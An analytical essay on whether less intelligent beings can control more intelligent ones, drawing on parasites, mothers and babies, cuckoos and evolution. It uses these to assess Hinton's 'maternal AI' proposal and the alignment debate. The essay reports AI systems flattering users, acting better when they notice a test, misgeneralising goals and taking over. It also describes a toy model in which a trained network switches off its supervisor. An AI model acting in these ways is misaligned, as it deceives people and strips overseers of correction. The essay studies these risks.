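Wolves are more intelligent than rats by most accounts, and in Yellowstone National Park they share their range with cougars, which are cats. *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore* (Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022) draws on 26 years of records and blood tests from 229 of the park's wolves. About 27% of the tests from 2000 onwards showed infection. Compared with an uninfected wolf, an infected wolf had about 11.7 times the odds of leaving its pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader.

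These estimates are very uncertain. Converted into odds, the study's 95% confidence intervals run from about 1.3 to 100 for leaving the pack and from 1 to about 2,100 for leading one, so the data are barely compatible with no effect on leadership. Wolves that were already leaders when tested were infected slightly less often than subordinates (24% against 30%), which is surprising if infection makes leadership so much more likely. Infection had no clear effect on whether wolves approached people or cars, or on whether humans or other wolves killed them.

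The study can't rule out that boldness leads to infection instead. A wolf that was already bold might wander more among cougars and catch the parasite there. The study's model predicted infection in 28% of wolves whose territory overlapped most with areas with many cougars, and in 5% of those with little overlap.

Meyer and colleagues suggest that bold leaders may take their packs into cougar territory, where other members become infected. If so, a single-celled parasite could affect the movements of a whole pack, but it would not determine where the pack went or make it return. The parasite might not benefit. Webster distinguishes manipulation from side effects in animals through which the parasite does not usually reach a cat. Sharks, for example, were 3.7 times as likely to attack Californian sea otters with brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma*, but the parasite cannot reproduce sexually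 in a shark.

About a third of all people carry *Toxoplasma*, so an effect on human behaviour would be the most direct counterexample to Hinton's remark. In *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?*, Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues (2016) looked for such an effect in 837 people born in the same New Zealand city within a year of each other. Of these, 236 had antibodies to the parasite at age 38. They compared people with and without antibodies on 27 measures, including personality, criminal convictions, accident claims and intelligence. Only one difference, on a memory test, was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would typically produce one or two such differences in 27 comparisons. The rate of suicide attempts was higher among infected people, but there were only eight in each group.

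A much larger study, *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults* (Israel, Merzon and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It matched 19,443 infected members of an Israeli health service with as many uninfected ones and followed them for nearly 13 years on average. Nearly all were women, because doctors there test for the parasite around pregnancy. The infected group's rate of car accidents was 22% higher, and its rate of suicide attempts was 82% higher. But it also had more back pain, fungal skin infections and hepatitis C, which suggests that the groups may have differed in circumstances that the matching missed.

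Pang, Valente and colleagues (2026), in *Does Toxoplasma gondii infection have a causal impact on human psychopathology?*, used genetics to try to avoid this problem. Some gene variants make people more likely to have antibodies to the parasite. Chance largely decides which variants a child inherits, so comparing people with different variants is a little like running a randomised trial. If infection caused risk-taking or mental illness, that outcome should be more common in people with the variants linked to antibodies. The researchers found no support for this, though they could not exclude small effects.

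The evidence suggests that the effect on people is small, if there is one at all. Even if the parasite caused every extra car accident in the Israeli study, a 22% increase would fall far short of control. Infected drivers would still decide where to go, and most of their accidents would have happened anyway.

### The fungus that makes ants bite

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants and control their behavior. According to *The First of Us* (2025), an infected ant first communicates less with its nestmates. It then stops foraging, leaves the nest and climbs a nearby plant. Leaving the nest keeps the other ants from detecting and destroying the fungus. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) reports that infected ants in a Thai rainforest came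 down from nests high in the canopy to low vegetation, where they bit into the veins on the undersides of leaves. The ant dies with its jaws locked. A stalk then grows out of its head and drops spores on the ground, where other ants forage.

The fungus does this without invading the ant's brain. Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, examined ants at the moment of the bite and found no fungal cells in the brain, though they found them almost everywhere else. They cut tissue into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and trained a program to tell fungal cells from ant cells. The fungus had entered the muscle fibres and formed connected networks around them.

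In Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, David Hughes, who led the research, compares the fungus to a puppeteer pulling a marionette's strings. He says the fungus may also alter the brain chemically from outside, and may leave it intact so that the ant lives long enough to bite. The experiment shows where the fungus grows but not exactly how it produces each movement.

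### Why such control works

Both parasites interfere with their hosts in a narrow way. *Toxoplasma* only has to weaken or reverse one of the rat's inborn reactions, so it doesn't need to represent the rat's plans or outwit it. The rat then uses its own intelligence to find its way to the cat, as competently as it would find food. The ant likewise supplies the legs, balance and jaws that its parasite uses.

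Natural selection fitted each channel to its host over a very long time. According to *Using machine learning to predict protein–protein interactions*, *Ophiocordyceps* fungi are typically specific to one species of ant and have evolved alongside their hosts for millions of years. Selection can produce control without the parasite understanding its host, because a very large number of less successful parasites leave fewer descendants. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary parasite gets into a cat from 10% of infected rats, while a slightly different strain does so from 11%. If nothing else differs, the new strain gains 10% on the old one in each generation. After 100 generations, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000.

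Parasites that control their host's behaviour are often so closely adapted to one host that they can't control another. de Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues (2014), in *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, infected several species of ant with the same fungus. The fungus could kill ants of every species tested, but it changed the behaviour only of the species that it infects in nature. Controlling an ant's behaviour evidently requires much more adaptation than killing it.

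The control also serves only one fixed purpose. The fungus can't make an ant climb down again or carry leaves instead, and a rat that has lost its fear of cats is no use to *Toxoplasma* where there are no cats. This isn't full control, but it meets the hardest condition, because the ant acts completely against its own interests. Hinton's "very few examples" should therefore include some parasites as well as the baby he usually mentions.

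### Could people control an AI in this way?

A fungus can make a carpenter ant bite a leaf, but people want an AI system to do thousands of different tasks, change course when they change their minds, and stop when told to. No known parasite has that kind of control over its host. People would also have to achieve this control by design and within years, while the system kept changing. The nervous systems of carpenter ants have changed slowly enough for the fungus to adapt to them, but developers replace their models every few months.

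The best reply is that developers can also search by trial and error instead of relying on planning, and can do so much faster than evolution does. They can run thousands of copies of a system, alter its internal workings directly and keep the changes that make it easier to correct. A parasite has nothing like this access to its host. If an AI system can be controlled through some narrow channel, this kind of search might find it.

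But developers would have to do much of the searching on systems weaker than the one that worries them, and de Bekker's ants suggest that what works on one host may fail on its relatives. The parasites could also survive failed attempts. If a fungal spore kills an ant without making it bite, there are countless others, whereas a failed attempt to control a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

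A more intelligent host may also discover how a parasite influences it. Rats can't learn that a parasite has changed their reaction to cats, but people have worked out how *Toxoplasma* spreads, and they can test for it and kill the cysts in meat by cooking it. An AI system much more intelligent than people could presumably study itself at least as well, and if it wanted to be rid of their control, it could look for the mechanism they used.

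## Mother and baby

Hinton accepts one exception to his remark, a baby's control of its mother, and he has always attached conditions to it. He told Lazarus in May 2023 that a mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying" and that she also cares a lot about the baby's welfare. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he added that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen".

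He has been less consistent about the gap in intelligence between mother and baby. In both of those interviews he called it small, which would make the case a poor guide to superintelligence. But *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quotes him a year later describing mother and baby as a case of "much less intelligent things controlling much more intelligent things". The later description seems better, because a newborn can achieve almost nothing by learning, predicting and planning, even though it has the same kind of brain as its mother.

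### How a baby gets its mother to act

A newborn can't fetch anything, explain anything or force anyone to help, but it can cry, and it has a face that most adults find appealing, with a large forehead, big, wide-set eyes, and a small nose and chin. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that these proportions trigger care in adults, which would also explain the appeal of puppies.

Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, tested whether mothers in very different societies respond to crying in the same way. They recorded 684 first-time mothers at home for an hour each in 11 countries, including Argentina, Cameroon, Kenya, Japan and the United States. The babies were healthy and about five and a half months old. The researchers timed every cry and every response to a tenth of a second and sorted the responses into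 five kinds. They then compared how likely a mother was to start each kind within five seconds of a cry with how likely she was to start it at other times.

After their baby cried, mothers were more likely than usual to pick it up and hold it and to talk to it. They were less likely to kiss it, distract it, or feed, wipe or change it. The five-second window may explain the result for feeding, which takes longer to begin. The odds hardly differed between countries, though there was too little data from a few countries to confirm every result separately.

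The study also included brain scans. When 43 American mothers heard recordings of their own babies crying, areas involved in preparing to move and speak became more active than when they heard a matched noise, as did the midbrain and striatum, which are involved in caregiving. Among 44 mothers in Shanghai, only infant crying activated an area closely involved in controlling movement, while laughter, babbling and a woman's crying activated areas less closely involved. Women without children showed a different pattern, but that comparison included only 12 Italians. Bornstein and colleagues infer that the response is automatic and begins before the mother is aware of it. The scans are consistent with this, but they can't show whether she could have ignored the cry.

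Hormones and reward help prepare a mother to care for her baby. Much of the best evidence comes from rats, because researchers can experiment on them. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups, but in 1979 Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange found that injecting the hormone oxytocin into the brain led many of them to start mothering. In 2001 Brandi Mattson and colleagues let mother rats choose between a chamber they associated with pups and one they associated with cocaine. About a week after giving birth, most preferred the pups' chamber, but later in the nursing period the preference shifted to the cocaine chamber.

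The trigger can be crude. Bornstein and colleagues describe experiments in which mother deer approached a loudspeaker playing the distress calls of young seals, cats, bats and humans, as if a fawn were in trouble, although they had nothing to gain from helping an animal such as a bat.

### Where mother and child disagree

Control is visible only when two parties want different things, so the useful evidence comes from conflicts between mothers and their children. In 1974 the American biologist Robert Trivers explained why such conflicts should arise even in healthy families.

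A mother is equally related to all her children, because each inherits half of its genes from her. Natural selection therefore favours helping one child only while that child gains more than the others lose, including those she hasn't had yet. But a child is fully related to itself and shares, on average, only half of its genes by descent with a full sibling and a quarter with a half sibling. Selection therefore favours a child that values itself twice as much as a full sibling and four times as much as a half sibling, as the College of the Holy Cross' *Parent-Offspring Conflict* sets out.

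Let *B* be the benefit of some help to the child and *C* the resulting loss to its siblings, both measured in surviving children. The mother does best to give the help when *B* > *C*. The child does best to demand it when *B* > *C*/2 if the siblings are full siblings, or *B* > *C*/4 if they are half siblings. Selection therefore leads offspring to demand more than it leads parents to give (Maestripieri, 2002).

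Weaning is the standard example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the *n*th month of nursing raises a baby's chance of survival by 12/*n* percentage points, and that each month reduces the mother's expected number of future children by one hundredth because she conceives later. In the twelfth month the gain equals the loss, so she does best to stop after a year. The baby does best to continue for 24 months, or for 48 if the later children will have a different father. Mother and baby both gain from nursing before month 12 and from stopping after month 24 (with full siblings), so their interests conflict only between those months.

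Trivers noted that the young animal is smaller and less experienced than its parent, and that the parent controls the food. He therefore expected it to use "psychological weapons", such as by acting hungrier or younger than it is. Selection would also favour parents who see through this. The parent still has more means of influence, and Trivers expected that parents would sometimes try to mould a child, against its own interests, into an adult who never reproduces.

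The conflict may start before birth. In *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* (1993), the evolutionary biologist David Haig described how cells from the fetus invade the lining of the womb and remodel its arteries so that they can no longer constrict. The mother's body then can't reduce the nutrients in the blood reaching the placenta without depriving her own tissues. The placenta also releases hormones directly into her blood. Haig proposed that one of them, human placental lactogen, makes her less sensitive to insulin, so sugar stays in her blood longer after a meal and the fetus gets more of it. Her body responds by producing more insulin, and if it can't produce enough, she develops diabetes. The hormone's importance is uncertain, because some pregnancies go normally even though the placenta makes almost none of it.

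If Haig is right, a fetus has more control over its mother than a baby does, because it acts on her body whether or not she notices or consents. But this is closer to how the fungus controls the carpenter ant than to how people could influence a machine by being lovable. Neither the fetus's intelligence nor the mother's plays a part, and her body still limits how much the fetus can take.

After birth, a mother can refuse to care for her baby. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected the evidence in *Mother Nature* (1999), where she argues that a mother's commitment depends on her age and health, how much help she can expect from the father and relatives, and whether the baby seems likely to live. In some years of the nineteenth century, parents in Florence left more than a third of all baptised infants at the foundling hospital, and infants in such places often died. Some of these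 parents presumably hoped the hospital would save a child they couldn't feed, but the babies' cries had not been enough to make their parents keep them.

Hrdy also reports that when poor mothers in nineteenth-century Paris had to stay with their newborns and nurse them for eight days, the share who then abandoned them fell from 24% to 10%. The mothers were as poor as before, so the most likely explanation is that a week of contact had made them more attached to their babies. This also means that a baby's influence takes time to develop, and even then one mother in ten gave up her child.

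### Is the baby in control?

Hinton describes a baby in a high chair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again. Hinton interprets this as an attempt to gain control. The baby gets the spoon back several times, but his mother can end the game by putting it in the sink.

Crying gives a baby some influence over his mother. It brings her to him, but she decides whether he needs milk, sleep or a doctor. If he screams at the sight of a needle, that doesn't stop her from having him vaccinated. Full control would include the power to stop her, and a baby can rarely stop his mother from doing what she thinks is good for him.

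Even in the obvious counterexample, a mother who gets up for her baby at three in the morning although she badly wants to sleep, the conflict is largely between two things she wants. She gets up because she wants the baby's welfare more than sleep. When hunger, exhaustion or despair weakens that motive, as in Hrdy's cases, the baby's cries have less effect. Bornstein and colleagues note that crying sometimes provokes neglect or violence.

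Cuckoos are a better example of real control. A common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs and chicks out. The warblers then feed it for weeks, although it has killed their young and its survival gives them nothing they could want. In 1999 Rebecca Kilner and colleagues showed that the chick does this with a rapid begging call that sounds like a whole brood. The warblers bring it about as much food as they would bring to four chicks of their own.

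Hinton could therefore add the cuckoo to his list, next to the parasites. But cuckoos and parasites might not be able to control a host that understood what was happening. Human mothers know that crying is a means of getting their attention, and many have read about the hormones, yet most still want to respond. The baby is a more hopeful example than the cuckoo because it shows that a much more capable party can willingly look after a helpless one for years. It is a weaker example of control, since the baby only signals when it needs care and the mother provides it because she wants to.

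The arrangement is also temporary. The gap in intelligence between mother and child shrinks every year, and the child needs less care as it shrinks. The gap between people and AI would grow, and people would need care permanently.

### Hinton's proposal

In a keynote speech on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton used his exception as the model for a proposal that developers build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. He said that any intelligent AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that people could not expect to dominate such a system. Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, reports that he compared it to an adult who gets a three-year-old to do something by promising candy. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going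 to replace me," he said, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*.

He still calls this a case of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, but his proposal is closer to giving up control. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI will be able to take over if it wants to, so "we have to make it so it doesn't want to". People would have to accept being the babies. He expects the heads of technology companies to dislike this, because they picture AI as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit.

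Hinton's plan still involves some human control at the start. Egan reports that when he returned to Ai4 in August 2026, he said we might manage to make AI care more about us than about itself "because we're still in control". He also expects to need more than one AI mother. He told Zhao that if a "rogue AI mother" appeared, only other AI mothers could restrain it.

Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build one, and Shibu reports that he said so in the first Ai4 speech. In Toronto in 2026 he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

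He is more confident that a caring system, once built, would stay that way, even if it could rewrite its own code. Most mothers, he says, would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts and stop minding when babies cry, because they know it would be bad for the child. At the Starmus festival, ABC Color reports, he granted that a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but said she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that keeps her awake.

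This is a good argument, within limits. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, so the change usually looks bad. But a system that cared about something slightly different from human welfare, such as people reporting that they were happy, would have the same reason to keep that goal. The argument also covers only deliberate changes. In Hrdy's evidence, circumstances wore down the mothers' care or kept it from forming, without the mothers choosing this, and further training could do the same to an AI. Hinton himself says only that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct.

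### Dignity, deference and the word "mother"

Fei-Fei Li, who heads World Labs and is known for her work on computer vision, disagreed at the same conference. She called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Her objection to the goal would stand even if engineers knew how to reach it, because even a well-kept baby doesn't choose its food, home or bedtime.

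One possible reply is that good mothers want their children to become independent. In Toronto, Hinton showed a slide stating that an AI with maternal instincts would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". This answers part of the objection, but by calling the potential "limited" Hinton concedes the rest, since people would never grow up in relation to the machine. A grown child can argue with a mother who misjudges what is good for him, or move out, but people could do neither unless the AI's care included giving way to them. Hinton would presumably add that Li's alternative assumes people can stay in charge, which he doubts.

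Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had recommended for years. In LeCun's design, engineers hardwire a system so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails. These guardrails, the machine's equivalent of instincts, would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simpler rules such as not running people over.

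LeCun's version answers Li's objection better than Hinton's does, because people would keep giving the orders. But submission and empathy conflict when someone orders an AI to do something that will hurt him or others. The AI would then have a reason to obey and a reason to refuse, and its designers have to decide which takes priority. A mother's empathy comes with very little submission, so LeCun can't cite her as proof that the combination works.

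Other critics object to the word "mother". Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that a maternal instinct exists in the sense Hinton needs. Many women feel no immediate bond with their newborns, and the bond often develops over time.

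Hinton acknowledged at Ai4 that social pressure also makes mothers care for their children, and he told Zhao that the wish to be the boss and keep AI subservient is itself a "classic male view of the world". The proposal also loses little if "parent" replaces "mother". In 2014 Eyal Abraham and colleagues scanned the brains of new parents in Israel and found that in fathers who were raising a baby without a mother, one area involved in emotional vigilance responded about as strongly as it did in mothers. Harrison Dupré's point about bonding is a stronger objection than the charge of sexism, because Hinton wants a motive that engineers can build in and then rely on. If human care has to develop through contact and sometimes fails to, his model is less dependable than the word "instinct" implies.

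The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, objects that human care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A computer could at best simulate caring, and the simulation might not last once incentives changed. For safety, though, whether a machine keeps protecting people in untested situations matters more than whether it feels anything. Thagard is right that biology sustains human care, and Hinton needs something else to sustain it in a machine.

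### Putting care into a machine

Nobody has a reliable way to do that. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) makes this point about superintelligent systems in general. The case of the baby shows two difficulties.

One problem is that crying is only a sign of what the baby needs, and a carer can stop it without meeting the need. Nineteenth-century parents and nurses, most of them well-meaning, quieted babies with syrups that contained opium or morphine, and some of the babies died. A system that learned to reduce signs of human distress might also find ways to suppress the signs without relieving the distress, and a more intelligent system would find more of them. Another problem is that developers have to check whether they have succeeded in making a machine that cares. Hinton warned at Starmus of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that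 cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI notices that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Tests could therefore fail to distinguish a machine that cared from one that behaved well only during the test.

When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh's *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) presents a mathematical version of it for a very small simulated world. Balogh thinks a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in his model a "mother" network trains a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves.

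Someone in this world asks for water about every second step, and the child must serve it within two steps. The child earns 3 points in thanks for serving clean water, but it can also earn points by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace it first. Balogh then asks what keeps the child helpful as its own task becomes more rewarding.

Penalties don't reliably protect the person. If the child loses 100 points for neglecting a thirsty person, it neglects him as soon as its own task earns more than 103, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold. Discounting the value of harmful actions fails in the same way. A single reward of 36 points outweighs a discount that halves the value, and about 34 million points outweigh one that divides it by a million. A veto does work in the model. The child learns a score for how acceptable each action is to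 the person affected, and it may choose only among actions that score at least one half, or the highest-scoring ones if none does. It then chooses among those according to its own reward. The score must also reflect later consequences, because putting off a request when the water is poisoned harms nobody at first but may leave only harmful choices a step later.

With these parts in place, the child caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes after the mother left. The score it learned with two people also worked for 128. But if at least 37.5% of the score's training data came from a source that always reported "everything is fine", the veto could start to allow neglect.

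The model makes Hinton's demand that care should come before the machine's own interests somewhat more precise. It helps much less with his claim that the machine would want to keep caring. The child's preferences are still about its own task, and a protected mechanism stops it from acting on the harmful ones. This is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's love. Balogh says he has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep the mechanism. He also tested the child against the mother only as its rewards and learning grew, and did not measure whether it had become more capable than the mother.

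In one variant, the child can switch the mother off while she is still training it. It does so when the thanks for serving someone are worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. If thanks are fixed at 3 points, the child switches her off once the task is worth more than about 3.7. It still treats the thirsty people as it should, but it doesn't show the same care for the mother who supervised its training.

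## Natural selection and human beings

Hinton's proposal depends on people having some say in the goals of the AI systems they build. Gorillas and moa had no such influence over humans. Campanella writes that the apes from which we descend "inadvertently" produced a cleverer species, whereas people are building AI "by design". He means this as a warning, but it is also the best objection to comparing AI with any of the animal cases. A developer chooses what a system learns from and which behaviour to reward, and can delete any version that misbehaves.

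According to the philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine*, optimists also argue, much as the biologist did to Hawking, that AI systems need not share evolved creatures' selfishness.

People who fear AI answer that natural selection did make us. It has no intelligence, yet it produced intelligent creatures by favouring the ones that reproduced most. Those creatures now use contraception to avoid reproducing, and drink diet cola for a sweet taste without the calories.

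### How selection on results produces motives

Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal passes on, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. A gene that raises this number becomes more common, whatever the animals that carry it are trying to do.

Wanting descendants only helps an animal that can work out which actions lead to them. An ape that cared only about its number of great-grandchildren would have to discover for itself why ripe fruit is better than bark, while an ape that likes sweetness can choose the fruit without knowing why it is better. For nearly all of our ancestors' history, sweet food was mostly fruit and honey, which are full of energy, so apes with a taste for it ate well and had more offspring. The desire for sex worked the same way, because sex regularly led to babies.

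Selection could not favour a desire for descendants over these motives, because an animal's fitness depends on what it does in the situations it meets. Two motives that lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations give the same fitness, even if they would lead to different behaviour in others.

Then people became clever enough to create new situations. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy, and the contraceptive pill allows sex without pregnancy. People still wanted what their ancestors had wanted, but getting it no longer had the same result.

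People obviously do not care only about fitness. In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes what creatures that did would be like. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would eat because they had concluded that food was necessary for reproduction. A woman after menopause would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, then kill herself.

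Some critics correctly object that natural selection has no aims, so nobody can disobey it. It therefore doesn't belong in Hinton's track record as a less intelligent controller that failed. It can still serve as a precedent, because the question is how well we can predict motives from the pressure that produced them, and selection is a pressure that produced human motives.

### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

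Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this precedent central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases their argument that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. Nobody could easily have predicted our taste for ice cream and sucralose, our use of contraception, or peacocks' liking for huge, bright tails. Similarly, developers who train an AI to be helpful can't tell what it will pursue once it has options that never came up in training.

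Evan Hubinger and colleagues had given the idea a technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for a program that scores well on some objective. They asked what happens if the search finds a program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, as natural selection produced human beings. The objective may fail to express what the developers want, which is a failure of outer alignment. The program may also pursue something other than the objective, as human beings do when they use contraception, which is a failure of inner alignment.

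Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI adds a reason to expect that a system's abilities will carry over to new conditions better than its goals do. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which expose the error so that it can be corrected. A goal that agrees with the training objective in every case tested so far produces no such errors. Humans therefore became capable of landing on the Moon without coming to care about genetic fitness. Yudkowsky also stresses that human motives stayed in line with fitness until very late in human history, even after the invention of farming. Contraception then arrived with a burst of other technology, and many of the conditions that had kept those motives in line failed at once.

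### Genomes and brains

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that selection is the wrong model of AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. Selection acts on genomes, which only set up a brain that does its own learning. By Pope's estimate, a brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one. For most animals, everything learned in those 20 years is lost at death. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, their knowledge grew about 100,000 times as fast as it could through evolution alone.

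On this account, human abilities rose sharply because evolution had been wasting nearly all learning. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training billions of separate learners and deleting them after each small adjustment, so an AI has no comparable waste to recover. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to fearing that all cars may explode because one manufacturer, run by "insane space clowns", used landmines as hubcaps.

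Pope makes a similar point about motives. He regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, whereas Yudkowsky's argument treats humanity as one system that was trained on the savannah and then deployed in the city. A woman who takes the contraceptive pill today never lived on the savannah, and her brain learned what to want from modern surroundings. Since she and her ancestors were trained on different data, it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

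The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if humans had turned out to aim consciously at genetic fitness, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI, so the fact that they don't has to be at least slightly bad news. This argument is sound, and it means that "no evidence" is too strong, though the evidence may still be weak. Mowshowitz is also not reassured by the point about separate training runs. He argues that if what a mind wants depends so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing the data and the methods should be less sure of what they will get.

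Pope's account fits contraception better than it fits sweeteners. Babies respond with pleasure to sugar within hours of birth, before they have had much chance to learn about food. This reward is genetic and evolved under ancestral conditions. People today correctly learn that diet cola provides it, but the reward is no longer a good sign of nourishment.

AI training can fail in the same way, because developers have to use rewards that only approximate what they want. People tend to approve of answers that flatter them, so a chatbot trained on their approval may learn to flatter. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model too eager to please, because the company had unintentionally rewarded flattery. OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days, whereas natural selection can't correct such a failure within a lifetime.

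### What developers can reach

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Pope set out the makers' advantages in an essay called "AI is easy to control". They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Their main reason is that an AI is a "white box" to the process that trains it. Selection keeps or discards whole animals. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, works out how a small change in each connection would affect the error, and adjusts all of them accordingly:

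new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is the strength of one connection, *L* is the error on the training examples and *η* sets the size of the step. A large model has billions of connections, and every step corrects each of them separately. Nobody can adjust the connections in a human brain this way, yet parents and schools still raise mostly decent people.

Soares answered in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having a model's connection strengths is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied there that Soares had missed the point, because the method gives more control even to somebody who has no idea how the system works. Pope is right about that, but *L* measures only behaviour on the training examples. Two sets of connections that behave identically on all of them have the same error, so the error can't steer gradient descent towards the one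 with the better motive. Finer access to the system doesn't remove this difficulty, which natural selection also had with sweetness.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a simple video game. They rewarded an AI agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. This answers Pope's point about separate training runs, because the same trained agent faced new conditions without further learning. But when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent went after it much more often.

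Natural selection could not use that remedy. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. They can also train on invented situations that have not yet occurred. But they have to think of the right situations, and a system that can tell a staged chance to seize power from a real one may behave differently when tested, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect".

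This is why the two sides disagree about what the good behaviour of existing systems shows. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist says that engineers often train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Soares compares this to watching squirrels breed successfully and concluding that they would never invent birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so their failure to do so tells us almost nothing about what cleverer squirrels would do. The comparison is fair for actions that need abilities a system lacks, but less fair for the many ways a present-day model could already cheat or mislead its users, where good behaviour is some evidence of how a more capable model would act.

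Belrose and Pope also argue that human values are easy to learn. Soares replies that an AI will of course understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. Pope says this too misreads their claim, which is that a system could easily build human values into its own decisions, and so would become aligned before it was able to destroy civilisation. Human evolution can't settle which would happen first. No human ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't connect that concept to their motives. Language models do have a concept of human welfare, and their developers can try to train them to act on it.

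Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that competition and poor coordination could lead to an AI takeover even if there were an easy technical way to make AI controllable.

### People still want children

Another reply is that natural selection worked rather well in humans. Most people still want food, status and sex, and most want children and love the ones they have. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that selection favoured specific motives like these, and that we still have them. If the analogy holds at all, an AI should be much more likely to do the things its training favoured.

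Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that human intelligence was an enormous success in evolutionary terms, since there are now more than eight billion of us. If intelligence commonly turned creatures against reproduction, he argues, we should find the ruins of civilisations built by earlier species, such as dinosaurs or elephants, that became intelligent and stopped breeding. But we would also find no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent enough to build anything. That leaves humans as the only case, and the outcome is still unknown. The United Nations estimates that women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with about five in the 1960s, and that more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population steady.

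*A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that people have accepted every technology that offered them more of what they like at the expense of their genes. It predicts that they would also give up their genomes in exchange for longer and healthier lives. This prediction is speculative, but very few people behave as if they valued their genes for their own sake. Donating sperm is an easy way for a man to have many more descendants, yet hardly any men use it to have as many as possible. When a Dutch court ordered one donor to stop in 2023, after he had fathered at least 550 children, most people found his behaviour alarming rather than enviable.

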